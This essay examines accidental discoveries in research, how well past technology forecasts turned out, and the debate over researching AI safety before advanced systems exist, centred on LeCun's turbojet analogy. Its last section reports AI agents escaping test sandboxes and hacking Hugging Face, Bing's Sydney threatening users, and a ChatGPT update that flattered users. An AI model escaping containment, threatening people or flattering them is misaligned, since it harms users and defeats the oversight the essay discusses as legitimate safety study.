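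Merton thought Walpole's definition too narrow, because an accident can also solve the very problem a researcher is working on. Yaqub, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, spent six months in Merton's archive and built up a database of 118 examples. He sorted them by whether the researchers had a defined problem in mind and by what the discovery solved. This gave four types, which he named after Walpole, Merton, the engineer and science adviser Vannevar Bush, and the economist Paula Stephan:

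- Walpolian: people working on one problem solve a different one. Pfizer was testing a drug for angina, a heart condition, when trials showed that it treated erectile dysfunction. The company sold it as Viagra.
- Mertonian: people solve the problem they are working on, but by an unexpected route. Charles Goodyear had spent years trying to make rubber withstand heat when some rubber mixed with sulphur touched a hot stove.
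- Bushian: people with no particular problem in mind solve one that already exists. In 1879 the chemist Constantin Fahlberg noticed a sweet taste on his hands and traced it to saccharin, the artificial sweetener.
- Stephanian: people with no particular problem in mind find something that solves a later one. In 1903 Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask, and its pieces held together because a chemical had dried to a film inside. When he later heard about people cut by flying glass in car accidents, he saw a use for it as safety glass.

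The boundaries are blurred, as Yaqub admits. A sugar importer was paying for Fahlberg's research, so it may have been less aimless than it looks. Goodyear had worked on his problem for a decade, although someone who considers only the moment at the stove might think he had none in mind. Still, the Walpolian and Mertonian types both occur in research that has a target, so a long list of accidents does not show that research works best, or only, without a target.

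### Asking the discoverers

Nobody has a reliable count of unintended discoveries. *Serendipity* (Sampat and Yaqub, 2015) treats the idea that research in one area often leads to advances in another as "a hypothesis, not a fact". In 1996 Juan Miguel Campanario examined 205 commentaries that scientists had written about their own highly cited papers. *Measuring impact in research evaluations* (2014) reports that 17 of the commentaries (8.3 per cent) mentioned some kind of serendipity.

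That figure could be too high or too low. Scientists may leave out luck because they want to look competent, or exaggerate it because an accident makes a better story. Merton acknowledged that many of the anecdotes people sent him were overstated, understated or legends. He wrote reminders in the margins to check them but never confirmed most of them. Yaqub required only that his examples be plausible, so his collection can illustrate what forms accidents take but can't be used to estimate how common they are. Even Röntgen's first evening is hard to check, because he left instructions for his laboratory notes to be burned after his death.

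These anecdotes are also selected in hindsight, since nobody collects stories about the contaminated plates that bacteriologists threw away, whether or not those plates were worth examining.

### Hindsight and TRACES

Two American studies in the 1960s reached opposite conclusions about whether the people who did the useful research had been aiming at a practical goal. Neither study relied on discoverers' memories of luck.

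For the US Department of Defense's *Project Hindsight* (1969), teams of specialists examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes and a transport aircraft. They traced the technology that earlier equipment of the same kind had lacked to 710 "events", each a new idea together with the work that first tested it. Of these events, 61 per cent were aimed at the requirements of a specific system. In a 1967 summary, the project's leaders attributed only 0.3 per cent to undirected science.

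The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, paid for a study called TRACES. Its researchers followed five civilian innovations, including the contraceptive pill, the video recorder and the electron microscope, back to their origins. According to IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), they classed about 70 per cent of the events in these histories as non-mission research, meaning work done for knowledge rather than a particular application.

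One reason for the difference is how far back each study went. Hindsight covered only work done after the Second World War, but according to its own report, some undirected research took 20 years or more to be used in a weapon. Much of that research would therefore have been too early to count. In TRACES, which went back further, 70 per cent of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with only 38 per cent of the mission-oriented ones.

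These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the cut-off mattered. Out of every 100 events in TRACES, about 70 were non-mission, and a 20-year limit would leave 21 of them. If the other 30 followed the pattern of the mission-oriented events, about 19 would remain. The non-mission share would then be 21 out of 40, or about 53 per cent. This is well below 70 per cent but still far above 0.3 per cent, so most of the disagreement must have other causes.

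The two studies probably reached different conclusions partly because they chose different kinds of products. A new torpedo is an improvement on an old one, while the electron microscope was the first of its kind. The studies also sorted events into categories that do not match, and each agency's findings favored its own budget. Lane (2023), in *H – Project Hindsight Versus Traces*, calls the foundation's studies "very unscientific" and argues that the foundation used them to discredit the military's results. The Department of Defense had an interest too, because its report supported continued spending on its own research.

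Counting events also treats them all as equally important. The transistor was one of the few pieces of basic science in Hindsight, as IEEE Technology and Society Magazine points out, and it counted the same as a minor improvement to a fuse. The Hindsight report itself acknowledges that people who knew nothing about how electrons behave in solids would have been unlikely to invent the transistor.

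Hindsight provides good evidence about the research claim, although that was not its purpose. About 41 per cent of the events for the Lance missile, and about 60 per cent for Minuteman II, happened after development of the missile had begun. In at least three projects, including Lance, officials had gone ahead after being wrongly assured that the necessary knowledge already existed. Engineers then filled the gaps with research aimed at an unfinished weapon. However, the study started from equipment that was eventually built, so it can't show how often research of this kind fails.

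### What medical research was for and what it produced

In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published a similar study of medicine. They chose the ten most important clinical advances of the previous 30 years in treating the heart, blood vessels and lungs. *In defense of "The scientific basis for the support of biomedical science"* (2010), by Speaking of Research, a group that campaigns in support of animal research, describes how Comroe, Dripps and their consultants went through 4,000 articles and judged 2,500 of them essential to these advances. Comroe and Dripps concluded that 41 per cent of the essential articles had no clinical aim when written, and that 62 per cent of the key articles came from basic research.

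Funders often cited these figures. Times Higher Education's *Key basic research study proves fatally ambiguous* (2003) reported Jonathan Grant's finding that the method was too ambiguous to rely on, and Grant, Green and Mason (2010) later set out to reassess the figures in *From bedside to bench*. Even if the figures were right, they would not measure accidental discoveries. A physiologist who wants to know how blood flows through the lungs, and finds out, has discovered what she was looking for, even though a surgeon may put the result to a use she never considered.

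More recently, researchers have compared the purposes of grants with the research they produced. In *Unexpectedness in medical research* (2024), Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues studied 90,962 grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. The NIH assigns each grant to categories such as diseases and fields of research. The researchers trained software to assign publications to the same categories, then compared the categories of the grant and the publication in about 1.25 million pairs.

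In 70 per cent of the pairs, the publication had at least one category that the grant lacked. Some categories are nearly the same, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health", and when Aslan and colleagues merged similar ones the share fell to 58 per cent. Allowing for the software's mistakes reduced it to 55 per cent. But only 13 per cent of publications shared no category with their grant, or 11 per cent after merging. The first measure would count a paper on diabetes and kidney disease as unexpected even if it came from a grant on diabetes.

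Aslan and colleagues also compared research that the NIH had requested on a particular topic with research that scientists had proposed themselves. Publications from requested research were about four percentage points more likely to have an unexpected category, after allowing for grant size and other differences. Grants concerned with a disease, however, led to a slightly smaller share of unexpected categories. These differences are small, and none of them supports the view that only scientists without a target find surprises.

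The main weakness of the study is that it used software to identify unexpected findings from the text, without asking the researchers. A scientist may have planned the work on kidneys from the start and left it out of a short summary. Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, raises a similar caution about an earlier study by Bhaven Sampat. He found that nearly half of the drugs he could link to NIH grants traced back to a grant in a different disease area. But some parts of the NIH fund basic research on purpose, so a use in another area need not be an accident.

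The rate also varies. Coburn, Yaqub and colleagues, in *Cross-disease spillover from research funding*, mapped 337,573 publications from grants on four diseases and found differences in how often research crossed from one disease to another and in which direction. To help explain why projects change course, Coburn interviewed 21 biomedical researchers for *Why researchers change direction*, and almost all mentioned serendipity. Several also recalled institutions moving malaria researchers to work on COVID. In the publication data, a COVID paper from a malaria grant would look like serendipity even if an institution had ordered the change.

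### How anyone can be prepared for a surprise

An unintended discovery has to be unexpected, but somebody also has to recognise it, which seems to require being prepared for it. Buzzoni discusses this as a paradox and compares it with Meno's question about how people could recognise something they know nothing about. For the philosopher Thomas Nickles, the difficulty is that scientists use methods to exclude luck, so a method of discovery based on luck looks like a contradiction.

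Louis Pasteur said that in observation, chance favours only the prepared mind. Popper held that preparation matters because it gives people expectations, and that most chance discoveries disprove a theory somebody held, perhaps without being aware of it. Chemists who found by accident that mercury speeds up a certain reaction were surprised only because they had expected the mercury to make no difference.

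Buzzoni considers this incomplete. He separates the mind's general ability to see a thing as something other than it appears, which no method can replace, from the steps others can later follow to retrace a discovery. The mould on Fleming's plate was a coincidence until he understood it, and then it became the start of a procedure that anyone could repeat. Buzzoni's account explains well how an accident becomes part of science, but it gives little guidance on how to prepare for one.

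People can be ready for a kind of finding without expecting any particular one. Fleming did not expect a mould to kill his bacteria, but he knew what dying colonies looked like and why they might matter. Herbert Simon's reply to Polanyi applies here too, since Fleming had a test for such a finding before he had anything that passed it. According to Yaqub, many scientists had operated on the African clawed frog before Michael Zasloff noticed that its skin contains a substance that kills microbes.

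Preparation can make an unplanned discovery much more likely. Suppose that one culture plate in 10,000 is contaminated in an informative way, and that a laboratory examines 50,000 plates in ten years. On average, it will see five informative plates. If its staff recognise one in fifty of them, the chance of at least one discovery is about 10 per cent. If they recognise half, it is about 92 per cent. In both cases, the staff could not say in advance which plate would matter or what would be on it.

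### Whether accidents are a reason to wait

The most careful writers who stress the role of accidents in discovery still recommend actively supporting research. Loeb (2012) argues in *How to Nurture Scientific Discoveries Despite Their Unpredictable Nature* that funders should support research without a fixed agenda because nobody can predict major discoveries. One of his examples is the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson found in 1965 while trying to get rid of noise in a radio antenna at Bell Labs.

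That example fits Loeb's advice, but it also counts against the view that research cannot aim at the unknown. Physicists had predicted the radiation nearly two decades earlier, and a group at Princeton was preparing to look for it when Penzias and Wilson, at Bell Labs, got in touch. The discovery was an accident only because Penzias and Wilson did not know about the prediction. The Princeton group would probably have found the radiation soon anyway.

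Many discoveries were unintended, but it does not follow that research cannot aim at what does not exist. X-rays, the mould and Agre's protein all existed before anyone found them, so they show that people can miss what is already there. A penicillin drug, by contrast, did not exist in 1938, and Florey and Chain's team produced one through deliberate work. Pfizer likewise had to run new trials before it could sell Viagra for its new purpose.

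Florey and Chain needed Fleming's accident to develop penicillin, but their survey covered antibacterial substances in general, and other people soon found some by systematic search. In 1943 Selman Waksman's laboratory in New Jersey discovered streptomycin, the first effective drug against tuberculosis, by testing one soil microbe after another. Once people knew that microbes could make useful drugs, they could look for drugs that nobody had yet seen.

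Accidental discoveries also depend on someone already doing research. Goodyear's rubber would not have touched the stove if he had waited for heat-resistant rubber to exist before starting his work, and Agre's and Pfizer's discoveries also came from research already under way. If unintended discoveries are common, that is a reason to start research early and let people follow what they find.

The defender is right that a target can be too narrow. A committee set up in 1894 to find a better way of locating bullets in the body would probably have paid for better surgical probes, not for the experiments with glass tubes that led a physicist in Würzburg to discover X-rays the next year. One of the scientists Coburn interviewed compared some funders to trains, which can only reach the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore the country on the way. Anyone who funds early work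 on a future technology can set a goal and still let researchers explore along the way.

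## How past forecasts of technology turned out

X-rays surprised everyone, but people had talked about flying machines for centuries before anyone flew one. In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the writer Arthur C. Clarke tried to explain why forecasters foresee some inventions and miss others. The book grew out of essays he wrote for *Playboy*, according to Arsov (2025), in *Quotes*. Most of its evidence on this point is anecdotal, but other people have since scored whole lists of forecasts, including Clarke's own.

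### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017) reprints a shortened version of a chapter in which Clarke describes two ways that forecasts fail. A failure of nerve occurs when a forecaster has all the necessary facts but refuses to believe what follows from them. One example is Simon Newcomb, an American astronomer who argued shortly before the Wright brothers flew that a practical flying machine was out of reach, although others had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. A failure of imagination occurs when a forecaster reasons correctly from everything known but does not allow for a decisive fact that is still undiscovered. Clarke thought this second failure "less blameworthy, and more interesting".

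His main example was the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who in 1835 described the limits of what astronomers could learn about the stars and planets. Comte wrote that they could work out shapes, distances, sizes and motions, but "we can never know anything of their chemical or mineralogical structure". Nobody could fetch a sample, and he did not think looking would be enough to tell what they were made of.

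In 1859, two years after Comte died, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed that it was possible to find out what stars are made of. Sodium in a flame gives off yellow light at two wavelengths, which a prism spreads out as two bright lines. If light from something hotter shines through sodium vapour, the vapour absorbs those same wavelengths and leaves two dark lines in the same places. Sunlight has dark lines there too, so there must be sodium vapour in the sun's outer layers. Every element has its own set of lines, and astronomers soon identified iron and hydrogen in distant stars. In 1868 they found a line in the sun's light that matched no known element. It came from helium, which chemists did not isolate on earth until 1895.

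Clarke's excuse for Comte, that nobody could have imagined the spectroscope, the instrument that spreads light out in this way, seems too generous. William Wollaston had seen dark lines in sunlight in 1802, and in the 1810s Joseph von Fraunhofer mapped hundreds of them and noticed that one pair lay exactly where a lamp flame has its bright yellow lines. Nobody yet knew what the lines meant, but Comte could have made the safer claim that no known method would show what stars are made of. Instead he claimed that nobody would ever find one, and new knowledge proved him wrong, as Popper's argument would lead us to expect.

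Clarke also claimed that no scientist could have predicted devices that run on nuclear fission, but a novelist came fairly close. Scharf (2020), in *A Failure of Imagination*, points out that H. G. Wells wrote in 1914 about aircraft dropping bombs that would release the "internal energy of atoms". Wells knew that atoms contained a great deal of energy because physicists had discovered radioactivity in 1896, and he could not have written the novel in 1890. He had no workable account of how to release that energy, and his bombs kept exploding instead of going off all at once. His novel therefore falls short of a reasoned description, though it is more than a wish.

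### What separates Clarke's two lists

Clarke sorted inventions and discoveries into those that people had expected and those that nobody had. His expected list includes cars, flying machines, submarines, spaceships, telephones and robots, but also death rays, invisibility, teleportation and immortality. His unexpected list includes X-rays, nuclear energy, radio, television, photography, sound recording, transistors and the discovery of what stars are made of.

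In The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, Kevin Kelly says he knows of no data behind Clarke's lists of such inventions. Clarke asked whether a great thinker of the past would understand the invention on seeing it and, as far as Kelly can tell, did not search old books for early mentions. Clarke believed that Archimedes or Leonardo would soon work out a diesel engine or a helicopter, but that a television set or a nuclear reactor would baffle them. Kelly adds that people expect an invention when they can picture it by analogy with something familiar, as they could picture a carriage without a horse. He suggests that unexpected inventions tend to use invisible forces.

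The telephone is a counterexample to both explanations. Its workings would have baffled Archimedes as much as a radio's, and nobody can see an electric current. Clarke presumably called it expected because people had long wished to talk to someone far away. By that test, television and sound recording also belong on the expected list. Magic mirrors that show distant events are common in old stories, and in a novel published in 1657, Cyrano de Bergerac gave the people of the moon clockwork books that speak aloud. The lists therefore mix two criteria, whether people had wished for what a device does and whether they could have understood how it works.

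The lists fit the histories of invention fairly well once we separate these questions. People can name a function thousands of years early, but they can explain how it would work only after someone has found the principle behind it. Naming the function doesn't help much with forecasting, because flying machines and teleportation are on the same list. A forecaster also has to ask which of them known physical law permits.

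Clarke went further and wrote that "The real future is not logically foreseeable." His own work provides a counterexample, since he had reasoned out relay satellites 19 years before anyone put one in place.

He also proposed as a law that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when calling something possible and very probably wrong when calling it impossible. He supported it with examples of famous sceptics who had been wrong. This is hindsight selection again, this time of failures, because nobody collects the names of scientists who correctly said that a perpetual motion machine would not work. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) provides a fairer test by comparing predictions that Americans made in those fifty years with what happened. Predictions that things would stay the same were about as accurate as predictions of change. Fewer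 than half of all the predictions had come true or were coming true, and experts did hardly better than anyone else.

Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technology less accurately than the technology itself. Kelly recalls Clarke making a similar point, that anyone could imagine the car but the hard part was imagining the vast car parks.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

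In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, of the Hudson Institute in New York, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to judge how the list had turned out. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, describes the method. Each judge gave each forecast a rating from 1 to 5:

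- 1: a remarkable prediction that came true
- 2: a good prediction that came true
- 3: not yet
- 4: wrong
- 5: what were they thinking?

Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 per cent of them passed. Under this rule, a forecast can fail even when most judges agree that it came true. If seven judges give it a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. Counting the judges' votes instead would probably have produced a higher figure from the same ratings.

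The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and television broadcasts from satellites straight to people's homes. Among the worst were human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for digging and mining. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. Computing and communications equipment had already been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967, and Albright attributes the difference to forecasters being able to extend that trend.

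The economist John Kay thought that even the good forecasts were wrong about the speed of change. In *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), he argued that anyone who extended the trends of the 1960s would have expected too much change nearly everywhere and too little in electronics. Some innovations failed for reasons unrelated to engineering. Automated grocery shops were feasible, he wrote, but people did not want them.

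Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates on their list, and Muehlhauser takes this to mean that they expected about that many to come true. He supports this reading with the book's second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 per cent. If those innovations were less likely than the main hundred, each of the hundred must have had a probability above 83 per cent. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were trying to predict the future, which allows a kinder reading, but a list of "very likely" innovations should still do better than 45 per cent.

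### Three science-fiction writers

In 2022 a small consultancy called Arb Research scored forecasts by Isaac Asimov, Robert Heinlein and Clarke. The work was commissioned by Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky explains in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that he chose the three because people call them the "Big Three" of science fiction, not because anyone had praised their forecasts. This was a sensible precaution against choosing forecasters with hindsight, but it may not remove hindsight entirely, because a writer whose imagined future looked silly by 1980 may have lost readers and dropped out of the top three.

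Arb left the fiction out. It collected about a third of the three men's essays, books and interviews, searched them for predictions about technology, and paid people to score what it found. These are the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead:

| | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving out ambiguous | Right, difficult forecasts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
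| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% |

In 1964 Asimov correctly predicted that by 2014 only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars, and that people would use the screens of their telephones to study documents and read books. He also expected, wrongly, that much ground transport would float a foot or two above the road. Heinlein did well partly because some of his predictions were hard to get wrong, such as that there would be no time travel. He wrote in one place that people would still be looking for a cure for the common cold, and in another that they would have conquered it, so one prediction was certain to be right and the other wrong.

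The percentages depend heavily on the ambiguous cases, which the table's shares exclude. Counting them all as wrong lowers Asimov's score to 35 per cent, and counting them all as right raises it to 56. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb generally assigned them a deadline using the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

Only 25 of the 458 predictions were about what technology could do, had a definite date, and seemed difficult to the scorers. Of these, 11 were right, 7 were wrong and 7 were ambiguous. That is a good result, but changing a few scores would alter it a lot, and the scorers had to guess decades later what had seemed difficult at the time. Some scores did change. Heinlein, for example, predicted that one electronic brain would control all the aircraft over a continent. Arb first marked this correct, apparently because planes have autopilots, but agreed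 to call it ambiguous after a reader objected.

Karnofsky concludes that the record looks "fine". He wanted to know whether forecasts about advanced AI deserve attention, and had already argued that they do, so he had some reason to judge the record leniently. He admits that there is no clear standard for "fine". Still, his modest conclusion that these writers were neither oracles nor clueless seems right for Asimov and Clarke.

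### Forecasts of weapons

The highest score comes from *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), which assessed 81 statements about the military technology of 2020. The statements came from five sources from the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists rated the statements in their own fields from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communication and computing averaged 0.87, while those about guns, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65, the same pattern Albright found.

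Several choices made a high score easier to get. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to judge. They counted a technology as available if anyone anywhere had built and tested it, was selling it, or was using it experimentally. Some forecasts were also about things that were hardly new. One was that a combat aircraft would use tilting rotors, although the V-22 Osprey, an American military transport with tilting rotors, had first flown in 1989. Most of the judges who marked that forecast gave it a half, perhaps because they were unsure whether a transport counts as a combat aircraft.

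Another disadvantage for the forecasters was that Kott and Perconti removed their caveats. They changed a forecast that a weapon might be available in 2020, if research went well, to a statement that it would be. They also scored the forecasts about two years early.

Other scorers have reported much worse results for long-range forecasts. Kott and Perconti cite a review by Fye and colleagues, who found that only 14 per cent of technology forecasts reaching 11 years or more ahead had succeeded. Part of the gap comes from the definition of success. Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful only if its date was wrong by no more than 30 per cent of the time it looked ahead. A device forecast in 1990 for 2020 would therefore have to appear between 2011 and 2029. If it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as a success, but Fye and colleagues would not.

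In a third study that Kott and Perconti mention, researchers in 1981 predicted which of 18 developments in mental health care would happen over the next 30 years, and got 13 right, or 72 per cent. Someone tossing a coin for each development would do at least as well about one time in twenty, so the result is encouraging but weak evidence.

### Why the same forecaster can score 7 or 86 per cent

Scores for the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions depend heavily on who does the scoring. A supporter claimed that 127 of 147, or 86 per cent, were correct or essentially correct. Dan Luu, who scored the futurists on a Wikipedia list, checked the list of predictions the supporter had cited and found 7 per cent correct. Karnofsky reports that when other people scored the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999, about as many were true as false for 2009, but the false ones for 2019 outnumbered the true by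 almost three to one.

Wording causes much of this disagreement. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) gives the example of a 1964 forecast that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The early internet may satisfy this if wide access means thousands of people, but if it means billions, the forecast was decades too early. The scorer has to choose between these meanings already knowing what happened.

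A forecaster's record also depends on how scorers divide a text into separate predictions. Suppose an essay predicts a moon base with a mine, a hospital and a hotel, and none of them has appeared. One scorer could count a single miss and another could count four. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* describes this problem in Spicer's attempt to extract Asimov's predictions from a newspaper article with language models. One model produced between 6 and 17 predictions from the same text. Of the ten predictions that a model and Arb's human scorers both identified, seven received the same score, after Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer together.

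Muehlhauser wanted to learn how accurate long-range forecasts tend to be, but concluded that he could learn little from old ones. Besides vague wording, he found that forecasters seldom said how confident they were, many seemed to have had no definite plan for checking the results, and the figures needed for checking were sometimes hard to find. There was also usually nothing to compare the forecasts with. This matters because a person who forecasts only easy things can be right every time. Luu, for example, gives a score of 100 per cent to the economist Bryan Caplan, who mostly bets against other people's rash predictions.

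These are good reasons to distrust any single percentage, but the scores still have some value. Albright's judges and the army's scientists worked independently on different lists, and both found that forecasts about computing and communication did best. Vague wording alone seems unlikely to explain that agreement.

### Forecasting a number and naming a new thing

The US National Academies define technology forecasting broadly, to include predicting the invention of a machine, its timing, its performance and how fast people adopt it, which are very different tasks. Muehlhauser's examples of forecasts precise enough to check include two for the year 2000. A 1980 forecast put the world's population at 6.35 billion, and it reached about 6.1 billion. A 1972 forecast put carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million, and the measured figure was about 370.

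These forecasts were also close, but that is less impressive because the quantities change slowly. The air already held about 327 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 1972, so the forecast implied a rise of 53, compared with an actual rise of about 42. The forecast was about 25 per cent too high for the rise, though only 3 per cent too high for the level.

A forecast that names a specific measure can still be far off. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that people were gaining almost half a year of life expectancy every year, and that within ten years they would be gaining more than a year every year. Luu puts the real gain at the time at about 0.2 years in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and it never came close to one. Kurzweil had extended a trend without a good account of why it should speed up. In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans recommends asking for that kind of account.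 The Wright brothers' first aeroplane and the Bell Rocket Belt of the 1960s could both stay up only briefly, but engineers had clear ways to improve the aeroplane. The belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so for a half-hour flight the pilot would have had to carry nearly two tonnes of it.

People can describe an achievement exactly and still misjudge when it will come. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experienced forecasters and specialists when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Both groups put the chance of this by 2025 at less than one in ten. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores.

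The organisers could write that question because the Olympiad already existed. Nobody in 1890 could have asked when physicists would split a uranium nucleus, since nobody knew that atoms had nuclei. None of the scored collections counts the inventions that forecasters missed, because scorers can only mark forecasts that somebody made. Kott and Perconti call this omission perhaps the most serious limitation of their study. A forecaster whose ten forecasts all come true scores 100 per cent, even if he missed 90 other important inventions. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* names mobile telephones and computers as successes that surprised even some of the people who made them.

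The record supports a moderate form of the prediction claim. People who forecast technology decades ahead have often got about a third to a half of their forecasts right, and more for computing. But they could not tell which forecasts would fail, and nobody has counted what they missed. The record does not support the conception claim. In 1967, for example, Kahn and Wiener described satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes, years before anyone received one.

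How much the record matters for the research claim depends on the value of early study. Suppose a government in 1967 had paid for one study of each of Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, that every study cost the same, and that only the studies of the 45 that arrived were of any use. The programme would have paid for itself if each useful study was worth more than about 2.2 times its cost. Cheap studies of technologies that could do great harm or good would not find that hard to meet. It would be harder if the innovations arrived in a form so different from the description that the studies no longer applied.

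## The dispute over studying AI systems in advance

People who study the safety of future AI systems risk doing work that doesn't fit the systems that are eventually built. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks nobody yet has enough of a design to study. His comparison with the turbojet is probably the best-known version of the research claim today.

### LeCun's turbojet

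In 2023 LeCun told the BBC that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Turbojets "were not invented yet in 1930", as TechSpot quotes him, and engineers later made them extremely reliable. Guillaume and Whittle had applied for turbojet patents by then, but nobody ran a turbojet until 1937, so his comparison is only slightly inaccurate.

LeCun gave the argument at more length in TIME's *Yann LeCun*. He said nobody would build the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people in it untested. Airliners became safe through decades of fine-tuning, which took detailed knowledge of mechanics and heat. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, he said, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. Engineers don't yet have a good design for a superintelligent system, meaning one far more capable than people at nearly everything,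 so they have nothing to refine.

Jet engine casings show how strong this argument is. A casing has to stop a fan blade that breaks off at full speed. A ten-kilogram blade moving at 300 metres a second carries ½ × 10 × 300² joules, or 450 kilojoules, about as much as a small car at 100 kilometres an hour. Nobody in 1925 could have worked out how strong to make the casing, because nobody knew how heavy the blades would be or how fast they would move. But engineers had been running steam turbines for forty years and knew that spinning parts can break loose, so a careful reader of Guillaume's patent could have foreseen the danger and the general remedy.

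LeCun made the point more sharply in May 2024 (the date is from Slashdot's *AI Threats 'Complete BS' Says Meta Senior Research*), after a researcher who was leaving OpenAI urged people to learn how to control systems much smarter than themselves. LeCun replied that people first needed "a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat". The fuller text in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun* compares the researcher to someone in 1925 demanding urgent work on controlling aircraft that carry hundreds of people over oceans at nearly the speed of sound.

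Yet LeCun has done early safety work himself. In his lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he proposed a machine with a "world model", a part that predicts what would follow from a series of actions. The machine would score each possible plan by how far it ends from the goal, add a penalty wherever the plan breaks a fixed safety rule, and carry out the plan with the lowest total. He calls these rules guardrails and thinks they could make the machine safe by construction.

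Suppose such a robot is fetching coffee. The short route takes 20 seconds but would knock over a toddler, so the guardrail adds a penalty of 1,000. The long route takes 35 seconds and breaks no rule, so the robot chooses it. But if the world model fails to predict that the toddler will be there, the guardrail adds no penalty and the robot takes the short route. Anyone can find this weakness by reasoning about the design before the robot exists. LeCun himself lists planning with inaccurate world models among the problems still to solve, so he and others can usefully criticise his design while it is still a reasoned description.

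LeCun proposed tackling the alignment problem, how to get AI systems to do what people want, by trial and error in sandboxes, computing environments closed off from the outside world. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their sandboxes during a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed leaky, badly designed sandboxes.

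He may be right about the sandboxes, but that raises a problem for his method. The trial and error is supposed to happen inside sandboxes, so someone has to work out how to build a secure one before testing a system that needs it.

According to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, LeCun made the comparison again on 12 October 2026, telling an audience in Seoul that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. He added that AI develops gradually in many fields, so an all-powerful system could not appear suddenly.

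### Time to prepare and room for mistakes

An earlier exchange shows how much the two sides shared. In a partly joking Facebook post in 2016, LeCun wrote that any danger of an AI takeover was at least a few decades away and would require a system designed to be malevolent. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, agreed about the timing and said that people who worried about AI had been saying the same thing. However, they feared that a system would harm people as a side effect of pursuing some other goal, not out of malevolence.

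If the danger is decades away, the case for starting now depends on how long the research will take. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), a review of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises Bostrom's view that keeping superintelligent systems safe is hard enough to justify serious work even if they are decades off.

Suppose the research takes 20 years, and the systems are equally likely to arrive in 20 years or in 40. People who start at once will be ready in both cases, but those who wait ten years because the average arrival time is 30 years will have a 50% chance of finishing too late. The calculation assumes that early years of research are as productive as later ones, which LeCun denies. He has also shortened his own estimate. In July 2025 he thought human-level AI could come within five to ten years, according to Digital Watch's *Steering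 the future of AI*.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply more directly to the claim that researchers need AI systems to study. On If Anyone Builds It, the website for their 2025 book, they maintain that there was plenty of research to do in 2015. They don't say on the site what that research would have found, and they admit that the claim made somewhat more sense then. Their argument about the present is more convincing. They say nobody knows exactly why Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, threatened users in 2023. They argue that existing systems could occupy researchers for decades, so nobody needs to build more powerful ones just to have something to study.

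In one case, early safety work clearly reached the later builders. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short videos of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. After about 900 judgements, the robot could do a backflip. Companies later used the same basic method on chatbots, with people rating written answers instead of videos. The researchers had developed it on simulated robots and video games, years before the chatbots existed. This supports LeCun to the extent that the researchers were refining real systems, but those systems were very different from the chatbots.

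It also introduced a fault, because people tend to give high ratings to answers that flatter them. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw an update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company could withdraw it because the harm was limited, and refinement depends on harm being limited. TIME added a note to LeCun's remarks about aircraft, pointing out that thousands of passengers had died through trial and error.

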